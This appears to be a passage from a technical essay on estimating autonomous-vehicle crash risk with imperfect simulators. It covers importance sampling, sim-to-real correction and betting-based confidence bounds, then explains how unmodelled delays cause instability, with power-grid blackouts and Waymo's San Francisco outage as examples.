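Suppose the scenario generator makes a child run out between parked cars on 1 trip in 10,000, and the simulated shuttle injures the child in 2% of those cases. The probability of an injury collision from this cause is then 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 in a million, per trip. The developer would have to simulate about 50 million ordinary trips to see 100 such collisions, roughly the number needed to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

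Importance sampling reaches the same precision with far fewer trips. The developer makes the child appear much more often and then corrects for having done so:

estimate = (1/n) Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here cᵢ is 1 if trip i ends in an injury collision and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the assumed probability of the trip's conditions in the town, and q(x) is their probability in the test. If the child appears on half of the test trips, each collision with the child has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 10,000 trips the developer should expect about 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, which is again 2 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need 5,000 times as many trips.

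The estimate is unbiased because q cancels out. A situation occurs in the test with probability q and is weighted by p/q, so on average it contributes in proportion to p. But p is the developer's assumption about how often the situation occurs in the town. If children really run out on 1 trip in 2,000, five times as often as assumed, the true contribution is 10 in a million trips, which is the shuttle's entire allowance. The estimate stays at 2 in a million however many trips the developer simulates, and extra trips only narrow the interval around it.

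The method also speeds up testing only for the failures that the developer aims at. In the example, 5,000 test trips have no child in them. If none of those trips ends in a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 600 in a million for collisions from all other causes, which is 60 times the target. A single collision among them would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from 2 to about 202 in a million.

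### Accelerated tests and the traffic they assume

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan developed this idea for whole streams of traffic in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They let the surrounding cars drive naturally most of the time and trained them to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, and which one. They reported that this greatly reduced the test distance without biasing the result.

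Training such cars is difficult because most moments in traffic are uneventful and give a neural network little to learn from. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) removed these moments from the training data in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*), so that the networks learn only from safety-critical data (Michigan Engineering, 2023). Feng and colleagues reported that evaluation became 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. They also tested a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware on motorway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add virtual traffic.

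These factors compare one way of testing with another in the same traffic model, so they don't measure how realistic that model is. Likewise, "unbiased" means that the accelerated test gives, on average, the same answer as a much longer test in that model.

Accelerated tests also need a simplified stand-in that predicts how the vehicle will respond, so that researchers can stage the manoeuvres most likely to end in a crash. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several stand-ins and concentrates on the critical situations in which their safety performance differs most from the tested vehicle's. A poor stand-in mainly makes the test slower, as long as the test can still produce every kind of crash and the weights are correct.

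A wrong traffic model is more serious because it biases the estimated crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) treats a realistic driving environment as essential for avoiding this bias. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so traffic fitted to them may crash too often or too rarely. The method therefore uses crash-causation studies to determine how much each human error contributes to each type of crash. It assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes, and adjusts the error frequencies until the simulated mix of crashes matches the recorded mix as closely as possible.

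*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulated traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The method tunes the simulated crashes to crash statistics, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison also covers human drivers interacting with each other, and they may behave differently around a slow driverless shuttle.

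Even when a simulation produces the right total number of crashes, the individual crashes can be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that existing simulations of dangerous situations are biased in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often different crashes occur. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes relevant to the simulated scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), importance sampling and similar approaches typically need fully specified prior probabilities, detailed data or a validated simulation model.

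### Adding the distance between simulation and reality

Suppose the developer has estimated the simulated probability as well as possible. The most direct way to cross to reality is to add a margin for the gap. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

d = sup |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)|, taken over all events A.

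An injury collision during a trip is one such event, so the difference between its two probabilities cannot exceed d. Therefore

P_real(collision) ≤ P_sim(collision) + d.

The inequality is correct but seldom useful when the harm is rare. If the distance d is 0.01, the bound is at least 0.01 even when the simulated shuttle never collides, which is 1,000 times the target of 1 in 100,000. A better proof can't tighten the bound without more information, because if 1% of real trips contain something that the simulator never generates, d can be 0.01 even if all of those trips end in a collision.

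The distance is also hard to measure. If the developer compares complete recordings, camera noise that has no effect on safety can push the distance close to 1, its maximum. If the developer records only whether each trip ended in a collision, the distance is the difference between the simulated and real collision rates, so calculating it requires the real rate, which the developer is trying to find out.

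Paired trips avoid some of this difficulty. Every real collision either also happens in the paired simulation or is a disagreement, so

P_real(collision) ≤ P_sim(collision) + P(disagreement).

If a thousand paired trips produce no disagreement, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is 3/1,000, or 0.003, which is 300 times the target. To reduce the bound to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 paired trips without a disagreement, or 3 million km on the road. Driving that distance without an injury collision would be enough to show, without a simulator, that the system meets the target.

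Some methods assume a limit on the gap between simulation and reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes one by Vincent and colleagues. Its bound is valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and a cautious assumption makes the bound wider. The shuttle's safety case has the same weakness, because simulated trips cannot test its assumed factor of 16, however many are run.

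### Correcting the simulation with paired trials

A developer can also use paired trials to estimate the simulator's average error and subtract it, without assuming anything about its size. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version SureSim. With N simulated trials and n pairs, the basic estimate is

real average ≈ (average of the N simulated scores) + (average of real score minus simulated score in the n pairs).

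Suppose the shuttle's 200 paired scenarios were a random sample. The shuttle failed 21 of them on the track and 20 in simulation, so the correction adds 0.5 percentage points. If it fails 9% of 10,000 further simulated scenarios from the same distribution, the corrected failure rate is 9.5%.

The correction makes the estimate unbiased, but not necessarily more precise than the track tests alone. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points for the track tests and 2.1 for the corrected estimate, because the correction is itself uncertain, with 17 disagreements among 200 pairs.

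Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, get more out of the same data by letting the simulation count for less when it predicts reality badly. Statisticians call this technique control variates. With the best weight and k additional simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(real score),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. In the shuttle's 200 pairs ρ is about 0.54, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. The developer would otherwise need about 280 track tests for that. With a correlation of zero, the simulation would save nothing, however many trials the developer added.

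The experiments show how much the savings depend on correlation. Badithela and colleagues had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and used 60 paired trials at a time. The first two rows below come from their work and the last two from Luo and colleagues.

| Test | Correlation | Effect of adding simulation |
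|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with software trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm with a general-purpose model, easy positions only | −0.05 | No improvement |
| Car's nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 138 pairs as precise as 807 real samples |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

When the general-purpose model also had to handle a harder starting position, the correlation rose to 0.59 and Badithela and colleagues needed over 20% fewer real trials. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real score from the simulated score and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6% overall.

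An inaccurate simulator can still help. Chen and Weng point out that the ideal simulator for SureSim has the same error in every trial, because the correction then removes it completely. If the simulated shuttle always stops half a metre too early, a few pairs of simulated and real trials are enough to show this. If it stops a metre too early in half of the scenarios and a metre too late in the rest, its average is correct, but it takes more pairs to establish that.

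SureSim's interval is valid for any number of trials if the score has known limits and the researchers draw all scenarios independently from the distribution they care about. The experiment only approximated the second condition. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so Badithela and colleagues took the additional simulated objects from other libraries and filtered out those unlike the real ones. The intervals from control variates have a weaker guarantee because they rely on an estimated variance. In tests against a simulated "reality" where the true value was known, these intervals sometimes contained that value less often than they should have.

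Both methods estimate averages. Luo and colleagues stress that extreme outcomes and known failure modes need separate work. For the shuttle, an accurate average distance to other vehicles would give little information about the 1 trip in 100,000 on which the distance is zero. If the shuttle exactly met its target, a thousand paired trips would have only about a 1% chance of including a real injury collision. The developer would almost certainly calculate a correction of zero and learn nothing about collisions that the simulator misses.

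### Betting against a failure rate

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a number of trials fixed in advance. But engineers usually look at the results after each expensive track test and are tempted to stop when the results look good, which raises the chance of error above 5%. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each trial, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. Engineers can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason.

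One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who bets against a claim. Suppose the claim is that the shuttle fails a certain kind of track test 10% of the time. The gambler starts with 1 euro, and after each test the money changes by the rule

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − μ)).

Here μ is the claimed failure rate of 0.1, y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and λ is the stake, which the gambler chooses before seeing the result. With a stake of −1, a pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the claim is true, the money stays the same on average, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

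By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20 if the claim is true. After 32 passes in a row the gambler has about 21 euros (1.1³²), so the engineers can reject the 10% claim with 95% confidence. To get the whole interval, they run the same game against every possible failure rate and keep the rates for which the gambler has never reached 20 euros.

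Chen and Weng use simulators to choose the stakes. Each of several simulators predicts the average score and how much the scores vary. After each real trial, the algorithm gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the result well, then uses the weighted prediction to set the next stake. Only real results change the gambler's money. Bad simulators lead to badly chosen stakes, which make the interval wider but not invalid. The guarantee requires that the real trials are independent samples from the conditions of interest, that the score has known limits, and that each stake is set before the result is known.

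Unlike SureSim, this method doesn't need pairs of real and simulated tests, so a developer can use predictions from a simulator that cannot reproduce a particular track test. Chen and Weng also prove that the bets are close to the best possible if at least one simulator has nearly the right average and variance. Adding simulators does little harm, because the penalty for not knowing which is best grows only with the logarithm of their number.

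Chen and Weng tried the method on artificial data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, a four-legged robot recovering from a push, and a mobile robot arm aligning itself with targets. Their intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. SureSim was not among the nine, because it could be applied to only one of the tasks. They had no matching simulators for the push and alignment tests, so they supplied artificial probability distributions instead. The improvement on those two tests shows that sensible guesses lead to good bets, but not that a physical simulator of the robot would add anything.

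When harm is very rare, no simulator can help much, because the gambler's winnings on each clean trip are capped. The largest stake that cannot leave the gambler in debt multiplies the money by 1/(1 − μ) after a clean trip. When μ is 0.1, the money reaches 20 euros after 29 clean trips, though a single failure would leave the gambler with nothing. When μ is 1 in 100,000, each clean trip adds only a thousandth of a per cent, and reaching 20 euros takes about 300,000 clean trips. With a perfect simulator, the gambler could know to bet the maximum every time, but the winnings would be no larger, so the developer would still need about 3 million km of driving.

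Confidence sequences are still useful for a fleet in service, where an operator may want to use operating data to certify software updates without deciding in advance how long the trial will run.

### Designing for the gap

If developers cannot remove the gap, they can design a controller that tolerates it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise. Their gap function γ(x, u) limits how far the simulator's average next state can be from the model's prediction, for each state x and command u:

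|average simulated next state − model's next state| ≤ γ(x, u).

To find γ, they run both from many starting states and repeat each simulated step 1,000 times. They add allowances for the limited number of repetitions and for the states between those they sampled. These allowances are valid only if random variation is limited and small changes in the state have limited effects. Finally, they design a controller that achieves its goal in the simple model even if every step is off by as much as γ.

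They tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from their earlier work, which ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the new controller collided in none. By the rule of three, that puts the new controller's simulated collision probability below 0.003 for the tested starting point.

The formal guarantee is narrower because it covers only the robot's average path, which reaches the target and avoids the obstacles with a probability of about 96%. Individual paths can still hit an obstacle that the average path avoids. For example, if the shuttle passes a parked van with normally distributed clearances that have a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, it will hit the van about once in 160 passes.

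The calculated gap was also loose. The gap in position was more than ten times the distance the robot could travel in one time step. It was almost constant, although making it a function of the state and command should let a controller be more careful where the model is less accurate.

The most important limitation for a safety case is that the experiments used no physical robot. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator closely resembles reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. A shuttle developer using their method would have to replace the detailed simulator with road or track data, which are far harder to collect. Even the simulated data for the wheeled robot took 8.7 hours to collect.

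### Wrong parameters or missing physics

Calibration seems to offer a way to close the gap before measuring it. The developer adjusts the simulator's parameters until its results match the track tests. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan warned that even the best parameters leave an error if the model itself is wrong, and gave that error its own term. In simplified form,

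measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error.

Here η is the simulator's output under conditions x with parameters θ. The model discrepancy δ is the difference between the simulator and reality that remains even when θ has its true value.

The measurements constrain only the sum of η and δ. The simulator in the earlier example omits the 0.2 seconds the real brakes take to build up to full force, so it predicts a stopping distance about a metre too short from 10 metres per second. Suppose the build-up is steady and the real and simulated shuttles both react in 0.5 seconds. The developer can explain the missing metre by a discrepancy of 0.1 × v or by a reaction time of 0.6 seconds. Over the shuttle's normal speeds, the two explanations give the same stopping distances to within about a centimetre, so further stopping tests would not tell them apart.

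The wrong explanation can lead to wrong predictions when the system changes. Suppose a faster computer halves the reaction time. A simulator calibrated to 0.6 seconds now uses 0.3 seconds, while the real shuttle reacts in 0.25 seconds but still has the slow brakes. From 10 metres per second, the simulator predicts a stopping distance about half a metre too short.

The developer needs other information to separate the effects of parameters from those of missing physics. A time stamp on the brake command would show when the software reacted, and a pressure sensor would show how brake pressure built up. Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach also lets the developer state beforehand how large and how smooth the discrepancy is likely to be. This can give more realistic error margins within the tested conditions, but not outside them.

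More data do not solve the problem either. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that trains a controller in many versions of a simulator, with parameters such as mass and friction drawn from a distribution fitted to real data. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the real system exactly and that no other distribution explains the data equally well. A brake model with no build-up time fails the first assumption, so more data would make the developer increasingly certain of a wrong value for the shuttle's reaction time.

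### From common outcomes to rare harm

A comparison between two designs is often easier to support than an absolute rate, as long as the simulator's errors affect both designs alike. To compare software versions 3.0 and 3.1, the developer can run both through the same scenarios and apply the paired correction to the difference between their scores. Badithela and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated rankings of robot control software agreed well with real ones.

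Absolute claims about common outcomes are also possible. Without simulation, 29 real trials with no failures rule out a failure rate of 10%, and 299 rule out 1%. At these rates, real trials produce enough failures to check whether the simulator predicts them, and a good simulator can save a useful share of the track time.

When a harm is as rare as 1 in 100,000 trips, the developer can split the event into parts common enough to measure. Suppose recordings from human-driven vehicles show, with 95% confidence, that a child runs out in front of the vehicle on no more than 1 trip in 2,000. Suppose also that the shuttle avoids a moving dummy in 300 staged runs that fairly represent such encounters. By the rule of three, the probability of a collision is then at most 1% per encounter, also with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives a collision probability of at most 1 in 200,000 per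 trip, half the target, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Simulation can help engineers find the triggers worth measuring in this way.

The result covers only one trigger, so the other half of the allowance has to cover every other cause, including those nobody has listed. Some of these arise from delays in the shuttle's own feedback loop and can occur with no child or wet leaves present.

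## How instabilities missing from the model arise

Feedback normally corrects errors, but a correction that arrives late can make an error larger. If the simulator omits the delay, the simulated shuttle stays steady while the real one swings from side to side. A simulator can also miss an instability if it leaves out how vehicles affect one another.

### How a delay causes oscillation

Suppose a computer in the control room keeps the invented shuttle in the middle of its lane over a mobile network. Let x be the shuttle's distance to the right of the middle. The computer moves the shuttle back at a sideways speed proportional to the last distance it received:

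x'(t) = −K x(t − T).

Here x' is the rate at which x changes, K is the gain (how strongly the computer reacts) and T is the delay between measuring the distance and moving the shuttle. With K = 2 per second, an offset of 10 cm leads to a sideways speed of 20 cm per second.

Without a delay, the solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−Kt), which shrinks towards zero for every positive K. With a delay, the shuttle can reach the middle of the lane and keep moving left, because the computer is still reacting to measurements taken when the shuttle was on the right. It then overshoots again on the way back.

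To find the delay at which the loop becomes unstable, look for an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting x(t) = sin(ωt) gives

ω cos(ωt) = −K sin(ωt − ωT),

which first holds at all times when ω = K and ωT = π/2. The correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late, and KT = π/2, or about 1.57. Below this value the oscillations die out, and above it they grow. At K = 2 per second, the longest delay the loop tolerates is therefore 0.785 seconds.

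| Delay, with K = 2 per second | What happens to a small offset |
|---|---|
| None | Halves every 0.35 s without oscillating |
| 0.6 s | Oscillates, with swings that halve about every 2.2 s |
| 0.75 s | Oscillates, with swings that halve about every 16 s |
| 0.8 s | Oscillates, with swings that double about every 42 s |
| 1.0 s | Oscillates, with swings that double about every 4 s |

If the network delay is 0.8 seconds and the simulator omits it, a 10 cm offset shrinks to 2 mm within two seconds in the simulation. On the street, 10 cm swings grow to 20 cm in 42 seconds and 40 cm in 84. Each swing from right to left and back takes about 3 seconds and is only about 5% larger than the one before, so an engineer who watched for ten seconds might not notice the growth. A simulator that sets the delay to 0.75 seconds instead of 0.8 also gives the wrong result.

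The 0.8 seconds may also be the sum of several delays, such as 0.1 seconds in the camera, 0.25 in the software, 0.3 in the network and 0.15 in the steering. Each team could reasonably decide that its own delay is too short to model. Allen and Kosterev warn of this in power grids in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (2013), where a few "insignificant" errors in component models add up and the models drift from the real system as equipment changes.

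The developer could halve the gain to 1 per second, which would double the tolerable delay to 1.57 seconds but make the shuttle respond more slowly. The choice of stability margin determines how much of that delay to keep in reserve.

### Growth along a line of vehicles

A line of vehicles can be unstable even if every vehicle in it is stable on its own. Suppose the leader briefly slows by 1 metre per second, and each follower slows 1.1 times as much as the vehicle ahead. The first follower slows by 1.1 metres per second, a difference a passenger would hardly notice. The twentieth follower slows by 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 metres per second. Engineers call a line string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass along it, and string unstable if they grow.

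A simulation of one shuttle behind one bus would not show the problem, and it might not measure the factor precisely enough for engineers to predict the problem. With a factor of 1.05, the twentieth follower slows by 2.7 metres per second, so an error of 0.05 in the factor changes the result by two and a half times.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) road-tested seven 2018 car models with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap to the car ahead. They drove more than 1,200 miles, mostly with one test car following a leader that made planned speed changes. They fitted a model with a sensor delay to each car, and the fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance the driver could select.

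The researchers then put seven identical cars behind a leader travelling at 50 miles per hour and had the leader slow by 6 miles per hour. The reduction in speed grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per follower, reaching 25 miles per hour at the last car. That car dropped below 25 miles per hour, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, and the system handed control back to the driver.

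The researchers had also simulated this test with the model fitted to that type of car. The simulation correctly predicted that the disturbance would grow, but underestimated how much. The last simulated car slowed only to about 33 miles per hour, which was fast enough for its cruise control to stay on. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected a rough ride, but not that a driver would have to take over.

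String instability is not always dangerous. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of one electric car, found that a moderately long line of string-unstable cars could dampen some disturbances. Human drivers also amplify disturbances, and the researchers who tested the seven models caution that commercial systems might do better than people. Some of their simulated lines ended in collisions, but the simulations did not include the emergency braking that real cars have.

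### Controllers that learn

A learning algorithm can make a simulator's errors more dangerous because it searches for whatever scores well in the simulator. Suppose the developer trains the lane-keeping computer in a simulator that leaves out the delay, and rewards it for returning to the middle quickly. A higher gain always scores better there, so training may raise K to 10 per second, at which an offset halves in 0.07 seconds. The real loop would then be stable only with a delay below 0.157 seconds. An engineer who cautiously set K to 1 per second using the same faulty simulator could still produce a shuttle that is stable with a delay of 0.8 seconds.

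Evidence that a simulator was good enough for an earlier controller may therefore not apply to a trained one. A track test at K = 1 would show the shuttle returning to the middle of its lane, as it does in the simulator, but would provide little evidence about how it behaves at K = 10. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulator, warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that they would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, or even rounding errors. The developer can train the controller with many different delays so that high gains score badly, but only if they know to vary the delay.

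Other controllers keep learning while in use. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains to reduce the difference between the system's behavior and the desired behavior defined by a reference model. By the early 1980s, theorists had proved that several such methods were stable. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) that these guarantees could easily fail.

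In their best-known example, the designer assumes that the system obeys y' = −y + 2u, where u is the command and y the output. With simple feedback, u = −ky, the assumed system is stable for every positive gain k. The real system also contains a component that responds within a fraction of a second, which the designer left out as too fast to matter. With that component included, the system is stable only for gains below about 17.

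Rohrs and colleagues added an oscillation of 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second) to the command. At this frequency, the omitted component makes the real output move in the opposite direction from the one the controller needs to learn correctly. The adaptation rule raised the gain past the limit, and the system became unstable. In another example, the command was constant, but the measured output contained a small oscillation at the same frequency. The gain drifted upwards until this system also became unstable.

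The proofs were correct, but they assumed the designer knew how many components the system had. Later designers responded by stopping adaptation when the error was small, or by capping the gains. A cap below 17 would keep the gain out of the unstable range in this example, but choosing that cap requires knowing something about the component the designer left out.

The shuttle could have the same problem if its software increased K whenever the shuttle kept swinging. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the loop is stable at K = 2, because the limit is 3.14. If gusts keep pushing the shuttle, the software may treat the swings as a sign of weak steering and raise K to 3.5. The swings would then grow even without wind, and the software would raise K further.

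### The western North American blackout of 1996

The two power-grid failures described here show what can happen when models omit delays, controls and couplings, even in systems that engineers have simulated for decades. AI did not cause either failure.

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America split into four disconnected parts, and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes the outage using records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest. At 15:42, a line near Portland sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines, and about five minutes later another line touched a tree. Thirteen generators at the McNary dam then began to shut down because their protection equipment malfunctioned.

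The generators in a grid turn in step, but groups at opposite ends can swing slightly against each other, which sends power back and forth along the lines between them. Damping measures how quickly these swings die out, and when it is negative, they grow. After the McNary failures, the swings at first stayed about the same size. Automatic controls then raised output at other dams to replace the lost power, which put more strain on the lines. Damping fell to −2.66%, which makes each swing about 18% larger than the last. When a long direct-current line to southern California began to oscillate too, damping reached −7.62%, or 62% growth per swing. The main lines between Oregon and California disconnected 75 seconds after the McNary generators began to fail.

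Bonneville's engineers fed the same sequence of events into the standard model that western utilities used for planning. In the simulation, the swings quickly died out and the voltage did not decay. The engineers had to correct the model in several places:

| Part of the grid | In the standard model | On 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line to California | Simplified controls kept its power constant | Its controls reached their limits and it joined the oscillation |
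| Automatic control of generation | Absent | It raised output at dams where this strained the lines |
| Large steam power stations | They responded quickly to the falling frequency | They responded too slowly to help at first |
| Dams on the lower Columbia River | Limits on their voltage support were missing | They could not hold the voltage up |
| Customers' equipment | Its current stayed constant | Air conditioners and irrigation pumps behaved differently |

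The corrected model reproduced the oscillations well, with damping of −2.62% and then −6.35%, but the engineers had calibrated it to this same blackout. The last thing they changed was how it modeled customers' equipment, because the simulated swings were still dying out too fast.

Western utilities later had to do more to keep their models accurate. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that power stations had to undergo baseline tests, with updates every five years, and that the results went into the models.

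A simulation based on an accurate model can still fail to show an instability if it has a line in service that is out of service on the real grid. In *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) used a validated model of the 1996 grid to simulate disconnecting each of the three lines between Oregon and California in turn. Damping was 4.79% with all three in service. It fell to about 2% when either of two lines was disconnected, and to −4.08% when the third was. A developer who tested the grid only with every line connected would have missed this instability.

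They also describe an event on 6 April 2026 in the eastern United States, when workers disconnected a line for maintenance near several solar power plants. Voltage oscillations spread over a wide area until operators reconnected the line. Initial analysis suggests that the plants' controllers and the weakened grid around them had together become unstable.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. On its summary page, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E attributes the failure to many interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and rapid disconnections of power plants. Its investigators call it the first blackout of this kind.

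Two oscillations came before the Iberian blackout. From 12:03 to 12:07, the grid oscillated at 0.63 cycles per second. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the final investigation attributes this to a converter, an electronic device that connects equipment to the grid. From 12:19 to 12:21, the grids of Spain and Portugal oscillated against the rest of Europe's at 0.2 cycles per second. Spanish operators reduced exports to France and connected 11 more lines. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that damping rose from near zero to about 6% after the first oscillation and 4% after the second.

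The measures also raised the voltage. Long lines that carry little power produce reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy and pushes the voltage up unless other equipment absorbs it. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the measures damped the oscillations and the voltage remained within the permitted range at that stage. Bialek's *Iberian blackout* (2026) gives the direct cause as overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability. Someone who simulated only the oscillations would have approved the operators' measures because the simulation would have left out their effect on voltage.

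Just after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Their settings kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output, so they also absorbed about 100 megavars less, regardless of the voltage. At 12:32:57, equipment near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. It had been supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars, so losing it raised the voltage further and more plants disconnected. This is also feedback, but it makes the deviation grow instead of shrink. Within 24 seconds of the Granada disconnection, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

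The corrective feedback was too slow because operators had to connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Albustami and Taha cite the investigation's finding that only automatic voltage control could have limited the rise in the last 38 seconds.

Where the voltage was measured also mattered. When the equipment near Granada disconnected, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. Protection devices often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of its transformer, where it can be relatively higher. A model that ends at the plant's connection to the main grid cannot reproduce these disconnections. Albustami and Taha point out that standard checks of the main grid ignore these devices' thresholds. The investigation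 also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

ENTSO-E's recommendations on oscillations cover modelling, but its simplified diagram of the blackout does not list a faulty simulation as a cause. The Iberian case is therefore weaker evidence than the 1996 case that a planning model failed, but it better shows how a remedy for one instability can make another more likely.

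EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) disputes that remedy. It argues that the operators treated symptoms, because several oscillations followed one another that morning, and that starting suitably equipped generators usually works better than connecting lines. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, did the review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with a stake in who is blamed. Its estimate of near-zero damping comes from periods during the oscillations, so it does not contradict the higher damping measured afterwards.

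EPRI also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning. Control rooms typically use software that checks grid safety every 5 or 10 minutes, so operators who switch equipment more often than that are acting on old results, like the computer steering the shuttle over a slow network. EPRI notes that the reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had.

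### Waymo's vehicles in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), knocked out mobile networks. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic.

Waymo gives its own explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many vehicles asked the same people for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Waymo acknowledges that the delayed replies contributed to congestion.

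Suppose the shuttle service has grown to 100 vehicles, and ten employees answer their requests for help. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so together the employees can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each shuttle asks once every ten minutes, so the employees receive about 10 requests a minute and most shuttles get a reply after half a minute. In a power cut, each shuttle drives for only a minute before it needs help again. The backlog grows until 80 shuttles are standing still, and each waits 4 minutes for a reply. If a poor connection also doubles the time per answer to a minute, 90 shuttles stand still and each waits 9 minutes.

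A simulation of one shuttle would miss the backlog, because the reply would come after 30 seconds at every dark signal. A simulation of 100 shuttles would miss it too if each shuttle had its own employee. The backlog is not unstable in the strict mathematical sense, because it stops growing once most of the fleet is waiting. But the calculation leaves out the fact that stopped vehicles also block other vehicles. According to a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, and clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first. That is difficult if the operator treats each vehicle as independent.

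Smart Cities Dive reports that, as the power cut went on, Waymo told its vehicles to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves, and that it later announced a software update to give them more information about regional power cuts. A fallback like this also needs testing with the whole fleet, since 100 shuttles that pull over at once need 100 places to stop.

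## Detecting instabilities the model leaves out

Even if a simulator omits a delay, engineers can work out in minutes how much extra delay the real loop would tolerate. Other tests need more resources, starting with large numbers of simulated runs, then real equipment, and finally the vehicle itself. Some instabilities may go undetected in all of these tests, so the operator also has to watch for signs of them in service.

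### Stability margins

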